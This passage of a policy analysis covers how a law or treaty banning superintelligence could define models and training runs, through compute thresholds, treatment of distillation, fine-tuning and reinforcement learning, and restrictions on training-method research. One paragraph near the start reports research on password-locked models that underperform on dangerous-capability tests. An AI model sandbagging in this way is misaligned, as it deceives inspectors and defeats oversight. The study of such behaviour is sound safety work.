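As accuracy per step rises gradually from 70% to 95%, the model goes from almost always failing the task to completing it more than half the time. A developer who tracks only completed tasks sees little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

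Abilities also change after training ends. In 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google tested a large language model on school mathematics problems. With the same weights, it solved 18% of them when the examples in the prompt gave only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. A capability clause would therefore have to state which prompts, tools and time limits officials use in their tests.

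Developers could also cheat on capability tests. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. An inspector without the password would have underestimated what the models knew.

A company acting in good faith could thus finish a training run and find that its model is illegal. The bill requires plans before development, which might reduce this risk. But officials could learn only the intended weights, data and chips from a plan, not the model's eventual abilities, so they would base their decision largely on computation.

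Measuring "most domains" in a finished model is also hard. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes an attempt by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others to define AGI in measurable terms. Their framework compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, such as mathematics, reading and writing, and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

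Developers would learn much more from a list like this than from the bill's general phrase, but whether a system is legal could depend on how the drafter divides the list. The framework counts storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two areas. Suppose a system beats people in five of the ten areas, none of them about long-term memory. The system is legal because five of ten is not most. If the drafter merges the two memory areas, the same system beats people in five of nine and becomes illegal.

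A count of domains can also miss a dangerous narrow system. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research would lead in few domains, yet it might build a broader successor. Casar has said the bill targets this process, known as recursive self-improvement, and the precursor clause on modifying a system's own functions appears to serve that aim.

### Generality

A model can also be defined by the range of tasks it performs, regardless of whether it performs them better than people. The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI models" this way. They must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and other developers must be able to build them into many kinds of product.

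Because those words are vague, the European Commission added a more concrete test in guidelines of July 2025. A model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above that threshold may still not qualify if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather.

The EU test separates the language models among the test programs from the scientific models. Training ESM3 used about ten times the Commission's compute threshold, but the model generates proteins and is not general-purpose. The table compares the EU test with two other definitions and leaves out the American exemption for published weights.

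| | Program | Intended result | More than 10²⁶ operations | Exceeds people in most domains | EU test for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | Spare | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | Spare | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | Spare | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| 4 | GraphCast | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute | Spares | Spares | Spares |
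| 5 | llm.c | Spare | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| 6 | Megatron-LM | In dispute | Spares; not a model | Spares; not a model | Spares; not a model |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Catch | Spares | Probably spares | Catches |
| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | In dispute | Spares | Probably spares | Catches |

All three definitions exclude the harmless programs, and no definition of the software did so without becoming easy to evade. But only the EU test covers Llama 3.1, and it also covers the hospital's model and many smaller ones that no one proposes to ban. The Commission can accept this breadth because its basic duties are mostly about documentation. The Act reserves stricter duties for the most capable models, and presumes that a general-purpose model is one of them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban could likewise combine a test of generality with a high compute threshold.

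Generality is a matter of degree, however. Microsoft's Aurora, a model of the atmosphere and oceans, forecasts weather, air pollution, waves and the paths of tropical storms. That range is wide for meteorology, but a lawyer would still consider it narrow. A model's generality depends on its data and what it can do with them, not on the structure of its network. ESM3, for example, is a transformer that processes proteins as sequences of tokens, much as a chatbot processes words.

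The Commission's list of outputs is clearer but leaves gaps. A model that operates a computer by moving the mouse and pressing keys produces neither speech nor images, and its developer could argue that keystrokes are not text. A drafter would do better to add computer actions to the list. The test also covers only models with broad abilities, so a legislator worried about engineered pathogens would need a separate clause for protein models.

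### When a modified copy is still the same model

A law that defines a forbidden model also has to deal with altered copies. The simplest way to identify a file is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the last decimal place of a single weight produces an entirely different hash, although the model behaves as before. Engineers routinely make four much larger kinds of changes.

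**Compression** often means rounding the weights. Storing the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the file from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. This changes nearly every weight, but the model usually loses only a little of its ability.

**Fine-tuning** moves the weights slightly. The resulting file still resembles the original closely, so an inspector who holds both can usually establish the relationship.

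**Merging** averages the weights of two models, typically two fine-tuned from the same original. If a weight is 1.8 in one and 2.2 in the other, it is 2.0 in the merged model. This takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. No data pass through the model, so it is doubtful that merging counts as training.

**Distillation** trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. The version with 32 billion weights outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. A distilled model may differ in size and design from the model that produced its training answers, and the two models' weights need not be similar.

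Legal texts and proposals handle such changes in different ways:

| Text | Rule for modified models |
|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Adds later training to the original operations; spares models derived from published ones up to a limit |
| EU guidelines | Treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the original's computation |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP |
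| Early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill | Counts the original as superintelligence if someone could easily modify it to qualify |

A model controlled under ECCN 4E091 stays controlled after compression or fine-tuning, because neither removes any of the operations used to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated this expressly for models made abroad. The entry has no rule for merging models.

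The entry's rule for distillation applies if more than 10% of a new model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single teacher model. The developer must then add to the new model's total the operations that generated the data and, if the teacher's weights are unpublished, the operations that trained the teacher.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, all written by an unpublished model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The small model's own training takes

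6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP,

about 2,000 times less than the limit. With the teacher's operations included, the total passes 2 × 10²⁶ and the small model needs a licence. If the teacher wrote only 9% of the data, the rule would not apply. It would not apply either if the company published the generated text, so a developer could free the model from control by posting its training data online.

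The EU's one-third rule mainly determines who is responsible. A third of the computation for gpt-oss-120B is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five million times the hospital's job, so OpenAI remains the provider of the general-purpose model. The rule works for documentation duties, but in a ban it would give little protection against small changes with large effects, such as the fine-tuning on ten examples that undid much of a chat model's safety training.

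Under a definition based only on capability, officials don't need to trace which model a copy came from, because they test each copy for what it can do. A compressed copy is legal if it has lost the prohibited ability, while a distilled copy that has gained the ability is illegal. But officials would have to test many copies. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than two million, and anyone can upload a new variant in minutes. The phrase "can easily be modified" would shift the burden to the original developer, who would have to foresee how other people might modify the weights.

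A rule based on computation avoids that testing but needs reliable records, because an inspector cannot tell from a distilled model's weights file which model generated its training data. The inspector would have to find that out from the developer's logs, the data centre's accounts or the people who did the work.

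## Defining the training run by its computation

Logs and data centre accounts record how many chips a company used and for how long, so officials can work out the size of a training run without understanding the resulting model. A law could prohibit only training runs above a stated number of operations, leaving anyone free to own, publish and rewrite PyTorch or Megatron-LM. Courts would not have to decide what the software is for or what the model can do.

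### The draft treaty's definition

Scher and colleagues base their prohibition on three defined terms. "AI" is any computational system whose work calls for thinking, planning or learning, or which acts on the physical world, on people or on computer networks. The definition expressly covers systems that operate in "varying and unpredictable conditions". A "training run" is any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, which are defined as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights. "FLOP" is the count of operations, with a rule for converting between number formats.

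The limits depend on whether the model is new.

| Training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Free | Needs approval | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Free | Needs approval | Prohibited | Prohibited |

When a training run needs approval, the developer's government gives the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing, at the training site, before the run starts. The body can ask for copies of the model during the run and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

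Scher and colleagues chose a numerical limit partly because it prevents disputes over wording. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They set the training cap slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, since they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with present methods and want a margin in case methods improve. They call many of their numbers best guesses that would need further study.

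Another precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, shows how much a numerical limit depends on what is counted. The treaty limited warships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The negotiators had to specify that they meant a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

The head of the technical body could also change the FLOP limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. A criminal statute with such a power would need a rule for training runs already under way, because a developer could start a run lawfully and be over the limit the next day.

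### Thresholds in other laws

Most thresholds in current or pending legislation are higher than the draft treaty's, and a developer who crosses them takes on duties but may continue training.

| Text | Operations | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | None, but officials can grant exemptions | Prohibition |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text; does a wide range of tasks | Documentation and a copyright policy |
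| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | General-purpose | Risk assessment, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Broad training data, general output, many uses | Published reports on each model, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million | Safety plan, incident reports |
| S. 2938 in the US Senate | 10²⁶ | None in the published summary | Federal testing |

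The European Commission (2025) first proposed 10²² for the EU's lower figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure tenfold because academics and non-profits had trained several of the small models behind the first proposal only for research.

California's law was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires officials to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. They must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A ban would need to meet both tests before anyone faced prison under it.

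MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts SB 53, which has no cost condition, with New York's RAISE Act, which as passed by the legislature added a $100 million training-cost condition to the compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a $100 million condition. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

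A price threshold spares developers with little money, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper, so a ban that uses one could loosen every year without anyone amending it. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40% of their peak speed takes about 70 million chip-hours. The law applies to that run if chips cost $2 an hour, for a total of $140 million, but not if they cost $1.40 an hour, for a total of $98 million.

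S. 2938 has the heaviest penalty among the American texts with a 10²⁶ threshold. According to Congress Docket, developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter because computation is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model. But they call it a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk, so they would use it to decide which models officials examine, and would generally choose safeguards based on that examination. They accept precautionary measures based on computation alone if officials can lift them later. A prohibition is the most severe measure of this kind, so the draft treaty's power to grant exemptions is important for more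 than accommodating industry.

### Counting the operations

The estimate of 6 × weights × tokens places four published models on these scales.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Draft treaty | EU | 10²⁶ laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Free | Below both numbers | Below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Needs approval | General-purpose | Below |
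| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | General-purpose | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Systemic risk presumed | Below |

A smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one if its developers use much more data. Among the European Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion weights took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens.

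The Commission also accepts a count based on hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved.

This formula can check the draft treaty's statement that 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. At the full 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations a second, the run takes

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds = 7.3 days.

No real run achieves the full speed. Meta reported about 40% for Llama 3.1 405B, and at that rate the 16 chips need 18 days. Scher and colleagues get a week because they assume the chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100. They call this "realistic but optimistic". The same chips would take two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ on these assumptions, and five years at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

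The two methods can also give different totals for a single run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward calculation and compute them again during the backward pass. This adds 2 FLOP per weight and token, so the chips perform 8 while the formula counts only 6. A run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula is then 1.07 × 10²⁴ by the hardware count, which makes it legal by the formula but a crime by the hardware count. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work, but the draft treaty's definitions don't address it.

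Estimates are uncertain too. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²³ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁴. This error is harmless when the consequence is more paperwork. A ban could use the planned figure to determine whether a run may start, and a log from the chips to determine when it must stop.

### Converting between number formats

The draft treaty counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company that trains in 8 bits cannot halve its count by treating each operation as half a 16-bit operation. For 64-bit work, the equivalent is higher, but the draft contains no formula for calculating it, and the choice of formula greatly changes the limit.

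| How officials might convert | 16-bit operations per 64-bit operation | 64-bit operations that reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Count all formats equally, as in the EU | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| By number of bits | 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| By speed on an H100 | About 15 | About 7 × 10²² |
| By speed on a B300 | Roughly 2,000 | About 5 × 10²⁰ |

The number of bits is the most likely reading, because the draft measures chip speed that way. On that reading, 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in double precision (64-bit arithmetic) would require approval. The rule would burden scientists who train networks in double precision, as chemists often do to predict the forces between atoms. It would not prevent evasion, because training a language model in 64 bits would only slow a company down.

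Counting every operation once, whatever its format, keeps only the useful half of the rule. California's wording has the further advantage of covering "integer or floating-point operations". Researchers have trained networks largely with 8-bit integers, and a developer who did so could argue that a limit on floating-point operations did not apply.

### The words that exclude scientific programs

The weather analysis takes at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the draft treaty's lowest limit, so it is currently too small to be covered, however a training run is defined. The cosmology simulation takes up to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above that limit. Whether the treaty covers such large scientific calculations depends on the terms "optimizes", "an AI's" and "parameters" in its definition of a training run.

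The cosmology simulation falls outside "optimizes" because it makes nothing better or smaller and only follows the particles. PyMC's main method also falls outside, since it collects plausible values and does not search for the best one. But that exclusion creates an opening for developers of large networks. Compare ordinary gradient descent with a sampling method called Langevin dynamics:

gradient descent: new weight = old weight − step × derivative

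Langevin dynamics: new weight = old weight − step × derivative + a small random number.

With little enough noise, sampling and optimization train a network to nearly the same result, so a company could claim it was sampling rather than optimizing. The draft's mention of "other search/learning methods" might defeat that claim, but "adjusts" would be a safer verb.

The words "an AI's" exclude very little. A weather forecasting system works under varying and unpredictable conditions, and a statistics package improves its estimates with more data, so both could count as AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition is possibly too broad. They had spellcheckers in mind, but the same concern applies to weather forecasting software.

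The weather analysis uses derivatives to optimize, but it falls outside the definition only because temperatures and winds are not "parameters", since they do not specify how information passes through a neural network. The parenthetical wording about parameters therefore excludes the whole field of data assimilation, however fast its computers become.

The drafters defined AI broadly so that researchers could not avoid the rules by building a new kind of system. Because of the parenthesis, however, adjusting a new system that had no neural network would not count as a training run, even though the system would count as AI. Deleting the parenthesis would close that gap but would also bring the weather centre's computation under the definition. A better wording might cover weights and "any other values that a system keeps and uses to process new inputs". This would exclude the forecasters'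 fitted state of the atmosphere, which they replace within hours, because it describes one moment and is not a lasting rule for handling new data. The wording would cover the coefficients of a statistical model, but fitting one rarely takes anywhere near 10²² FLOP.

The table applies the draft's limits on training runs to the test programs and leaves out its separate restrictions on research.

| | Program | Intended result | Result | What decides it |
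|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | Spare | Spares | "Parameters", and size |
| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | Spare | Spares | Size, and mostly "optimizes" |
| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | Spare | Spares | "Optimizes" and "parameters" |
| 4 | GraphCast | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute | Spares, perhaps with approval | Size |
| 5 | llm.c | Spare | Spares | Size |
| 6 | Megatron-LM | In dispute | Spares | A library is not a run |
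| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Catch | Catches | Size |
| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | In dispute | Spares | Size |

Defining the training run by its computation came closer to the intended results than any definition of the software that was also hard to evade. GraphCast is a borderline case for approval. Its figure of 2.1 × 10²² FLOP assumes that the chips ran at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the figure is 8.5 × 10²¹, below the approval threshold. ESM3, the protein model that would need an exemption, is only 7% over the threshold for prohibition.

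### Training in several steps

The draft treaty limits each run separately. A company could train a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then train it further in ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run would be under its limit, and the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but the company could point out that the text allows each of them.

The obvious fix is to add up the computation from all the runs. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is cumulative, and SB 53 counts the original training along with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission also adds up the training of models that a developer merges, so a company can't avoid the limit by training four models below it and averaging them.

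A ban cannot copy this unchanged, because gpt-oss-120B is already at 5 × 10²⁴ and the hospital would break the law with the first token it trained on. For models older than the law, the clause should count only training after the law takes effect. Someone must then keep a running total of that computation as weights pass from one developer to the next, and a person who downloads a modified model may not know how much earlier users added. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the EU's fallback for a similar problem, under which developers who cannot estimate the original computation may measure their changes against fixed thresholds.

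Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training. They start from a published scaling law, a formula for how error falls as computation grows, and treat a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. The computation must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1%, so the rule spares it.

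This suits a reporting duty better than a ban. For gpt-oss-120B, 15% of the original computation is 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than seven times the draft treaty's limit on further training. The calculation also concerns average prediction error, which may change very little even when a particular behaviour changes completely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a report that one method drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

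In another technique, model expansion, developers add untrained weights to a trained model and continue training. Studies have found that this uses 20% to 76% less computation than training the large model from scratch. Including the small model's training in the count barely raises the total. In one example, the expanded model needed about half the usual computation, and training the small model accounted for only 1% of the total. One proposed remedy is a lower threshold for expanded models, which in the draft treaty would be between 2 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

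### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving post-training out of the count because scaling laws describe only pre-training, post-training usually takes about 1% as much computation, and developers repeat it too often to measure. Some later models appear to have used a much larger share for post-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

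A law that includes reinforcement learning has to say which part of it counts. Suppose a model with 50 billion weights generates a trillion tokens of answers, and the developer uses the best quarter to adjust the weights:

generating: 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1 × 10²³ FLOP

adjusting: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

This run is within the draft treaty's limit for existing models if only adjusting the weights counts, but 75% over it if generating answers counts too. The treaty's phrase "computational process that optimizes" could support either reading. For most models, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to changing the weights. For the 10²⁵ test, it counts everything that adds to the model's abilities except the training of reward models, the separate networks that score the answers. A ban should count the whole cycle, including answers that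 the developer throws away, because much of the improvement comes from the search for good answers.

### Learning from another model's output

A developer can also generate text with one model and train another on it later. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth to train a model with 8 billion weights:

generating: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

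training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The draft treaty seems to count only the second figure, because generating the text adjusts no weights. The Commission's 10²⁵ test would count both, including the computation spent on discarded text. It exempts publicly available text, since developers cannot tell such text from the rest of the web. The developer could therefore remove 98% of the total by posting the data online, as under the American export rule for weights. A ban could withhold the exemption from text that the developer generated or paid for.

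In distillation, the computation used to train the teacher model also matters, but the Commission leaves it out. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a company could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only a small student that falls below the threshold. They propose two fixes.

The first option is to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. In a ban, this would reach too far, because a clinic that fine-tuned a small model on sample letters from a large chatbot would commit an offence. To avoid this, the New York legislature's version covered distilled models only if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

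The second repair divides the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces computation. Pistillo and Villalobos put this factor at up to ten, which would set the draft treaty's limit at 10²³ FLOP. The tenfold figure is at the high end. It rests partly on students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and smaller students usually lose some ability. In the direct comparison they present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. That is a factor of 2.5, which would put the limit at 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

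### Computation spent when people use the model

Extra computation at the time of use can also improve a model's performance. A user can have the model write a thousand answers and keep the best, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation. The gains then level off in most fields, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times the usual computation can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. With a hundredfold substitution, a model trained with a legal 10²⁴ FLOP could do some of the work of one trained with 10²⁶.

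Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation into training FLOP and add it to the total. Of their proposed fixes, this is the hardest to include in a definition of a training run, because the run is over when users decide how many answers to generate. The same weights would be legal or illegal depending on whether an office asked once or a thousand times. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that officials would also have to monitor the use of hundreds of models. They expect cost to limit the practice somewhat, since every request becomes more expensive. But cost would do little to deter a company that needs only a few very good answers, for example to a question in AI research.

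### Whether the number still tracks ability

With a given method, more computation reliably lowers a model's error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Computation thresholds depend on this relationship. Pistillo and Villalobos report that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the law should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks".

Evidence from 2025 gave his question more weight. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training computation than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. More directly relevant to the draft treaty is a smaller model, one of those that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. It has 7 billion weights, and its original training on 18 trillion tokens had taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. After the fine-tuning, it solved 55.5% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared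 with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison covers only mathematics, and GPT-4o did not reason at length before answering. Still, the small model's own training, including the fine-tuning, took less than 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

Some critics would regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that duties fall on firms that spend heavily on AI research. SB 53 partly follows this approach by placing additional duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. That approach works for safety plans, but a ban has to apply to small and secret projects too.

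Heim and Koessler accept that tests of ability track risk more closely than computation does. But they argue that officials can run such tests only on a model that already exists, whereas a filter has to work early. The Sanders–Casar bill uses both computation and tests of ability.

A reporting rule works badly if the amount of training computation ranks models in the wrong order, because officials then examine the wrong ones, but a ban can still work. If it prohibits weak models above 10²⁴ FLOP, society loses some useful products, which exemptions can partly restore. The ban fails only if someone can make a dangerous model below the limit, and every technique that saves computation makes that more likely.

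Scher and colleagues think their limits would probably be enough if governments adopted them soon, but that delay could make the situation worse. They cite models that reason at length as an early sign of this. They write that if anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments will have to control use as well as training, with more invasive measures than those in their draft.

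## Deciding which optimizers and training methods to restrict

A cap on training runs limits how many operations a developer may use, but a better training method can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on training methods as well as the size of runs. Officials then face the problem of defining software again, because they have to decide which optimizers, kernels and libraries count as improvements to AI training.

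### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Researchers usually measure an improvement in training methods by how much computation it saves. If a new optimizer needs half the operations to train an equally good model, its efficiency gain is 2, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what used to take 2 × 10²⁴.

The threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues assume comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, after two years a run at the treaty's limit would match a run today of

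3 × 3 × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To hold AI capability constant, officials would have to keep lowering the compute limit. It would fall to 10²² FLOP, the size the treaty now leaves unrestricted, in a little over four years. The largest chip cluster that may go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

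Most estimates from late 2025 are higher, though very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at 6× a year. Scher's own analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× Per Year* (2025), led him to expect about 20×. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply a lower figure, 2.23× a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these figures and gives 10× as a guess.

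| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What a 10²⁴ run would match after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23× | Not given | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's author | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10²⁶ |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× | 4 × 10²⁶ |

At 6× a year, a legal run would match Llama 3.1 405B's training within about two years. At 10× a year, it would match a run at the threshold in California's law in the same time.

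Scher measured how fast the smallest training run needed to reach each of several levels of ability on a common index shrank. The median rate was 16× a year, and the weighted average was about 60×. But the rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to nearly 30,000×. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a method with such scattered results was unreliable, though he agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

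Scher measured catch-up, or how fast later developers reproduce an ability that someone has already reached. Catch-up is quick partly because of distillation. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully train a stronger model to distill from, so distillation would contribute less once legal models had matched the best existing ones. The highest figures therefore probably overstate how fast a capped developer could move beyond today's models.

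The sources of past gains matter as much as their speed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a cap on the size of training runs would itself slow algorithmic progress. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

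The Epoch AI author suspects that better training data explains much of the progress since then. Under either explanation, a law restricting only new optimizers would have missed most of the gains.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft treaty covers research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
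- methods of distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent banned research. The draft contains no test for deciding between the two.

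Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. This exemption suits a weather-forecasting model like GraphCast, but it is hard to apply to a general numerical tool such as a matrix library, which has no specific application.

The draft separately defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include network designs, optimizers, data preparation, parallelism strategies and training algorithms. Article VIII does not use this phrase, but the definition is the best available guide to what its drafters mean by a training method.

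The draft also bars governments from assisting banned research, whether by funding, teaching, publishing or "providing controlled tools or chips". It never defines "controlled tools". The term could mean tools that come out of controlled research, tools on an export control list, or anything the technical body decides to control. PyTorch probably falls outside the first two groups, but nobody could be sure about the third. The draft also leaves unclear whether someone who posts a tool online assists every banned project that later downloads it. A criminal statute would have to settle that, for example with a test of purpose or knowledge.

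The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave another gap. Twelve improvements of 10% each, none of them dramatic, multiply to

1.1¹² = 3.1,

which is a full year of progress at the rate the drafters fear. Their notes on the article go further than its text, saying that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A developer would need to know which standard applies.

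### Five pieces of software

Five existing programs and methods show how much this wording matters. Because the treaty restricts research, the question for each is whether its developers could have created it, or could now improve it, under Article VIII.

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a faster kernel for attention. The ordinary calculation compares every token with every other and stores the whole table of results in the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's much faster internal memory, without ever storing the whole table. In the original tests, it trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a common alternative, with the same result apart from rounding.

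FlashAttention saves chip time without reducing the number of operations. Article VIII does not specify whether "computational resources" means FLOP or chip time. If it means FLOP, the measure the treaty uses for its limits, FlashAttention saves nothing and the article does not cover it. If it means chip time, a threefold saving is surely dramatic. FlashAttention has no established use outside AI, although OpenFold, a program that predicts protein structures, supports it.

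Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, raises a different difficulty. It averages recent derivatives for each matrix of weights, then evens out the result so that a few directions do not dominate the update. The evening-out relies on a repeated calculation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. For a single number, the basic version is

new x = ½ × x × (3 − x²),

which takes 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, approaching 1. Muon applies a faster variant to whole matrices.

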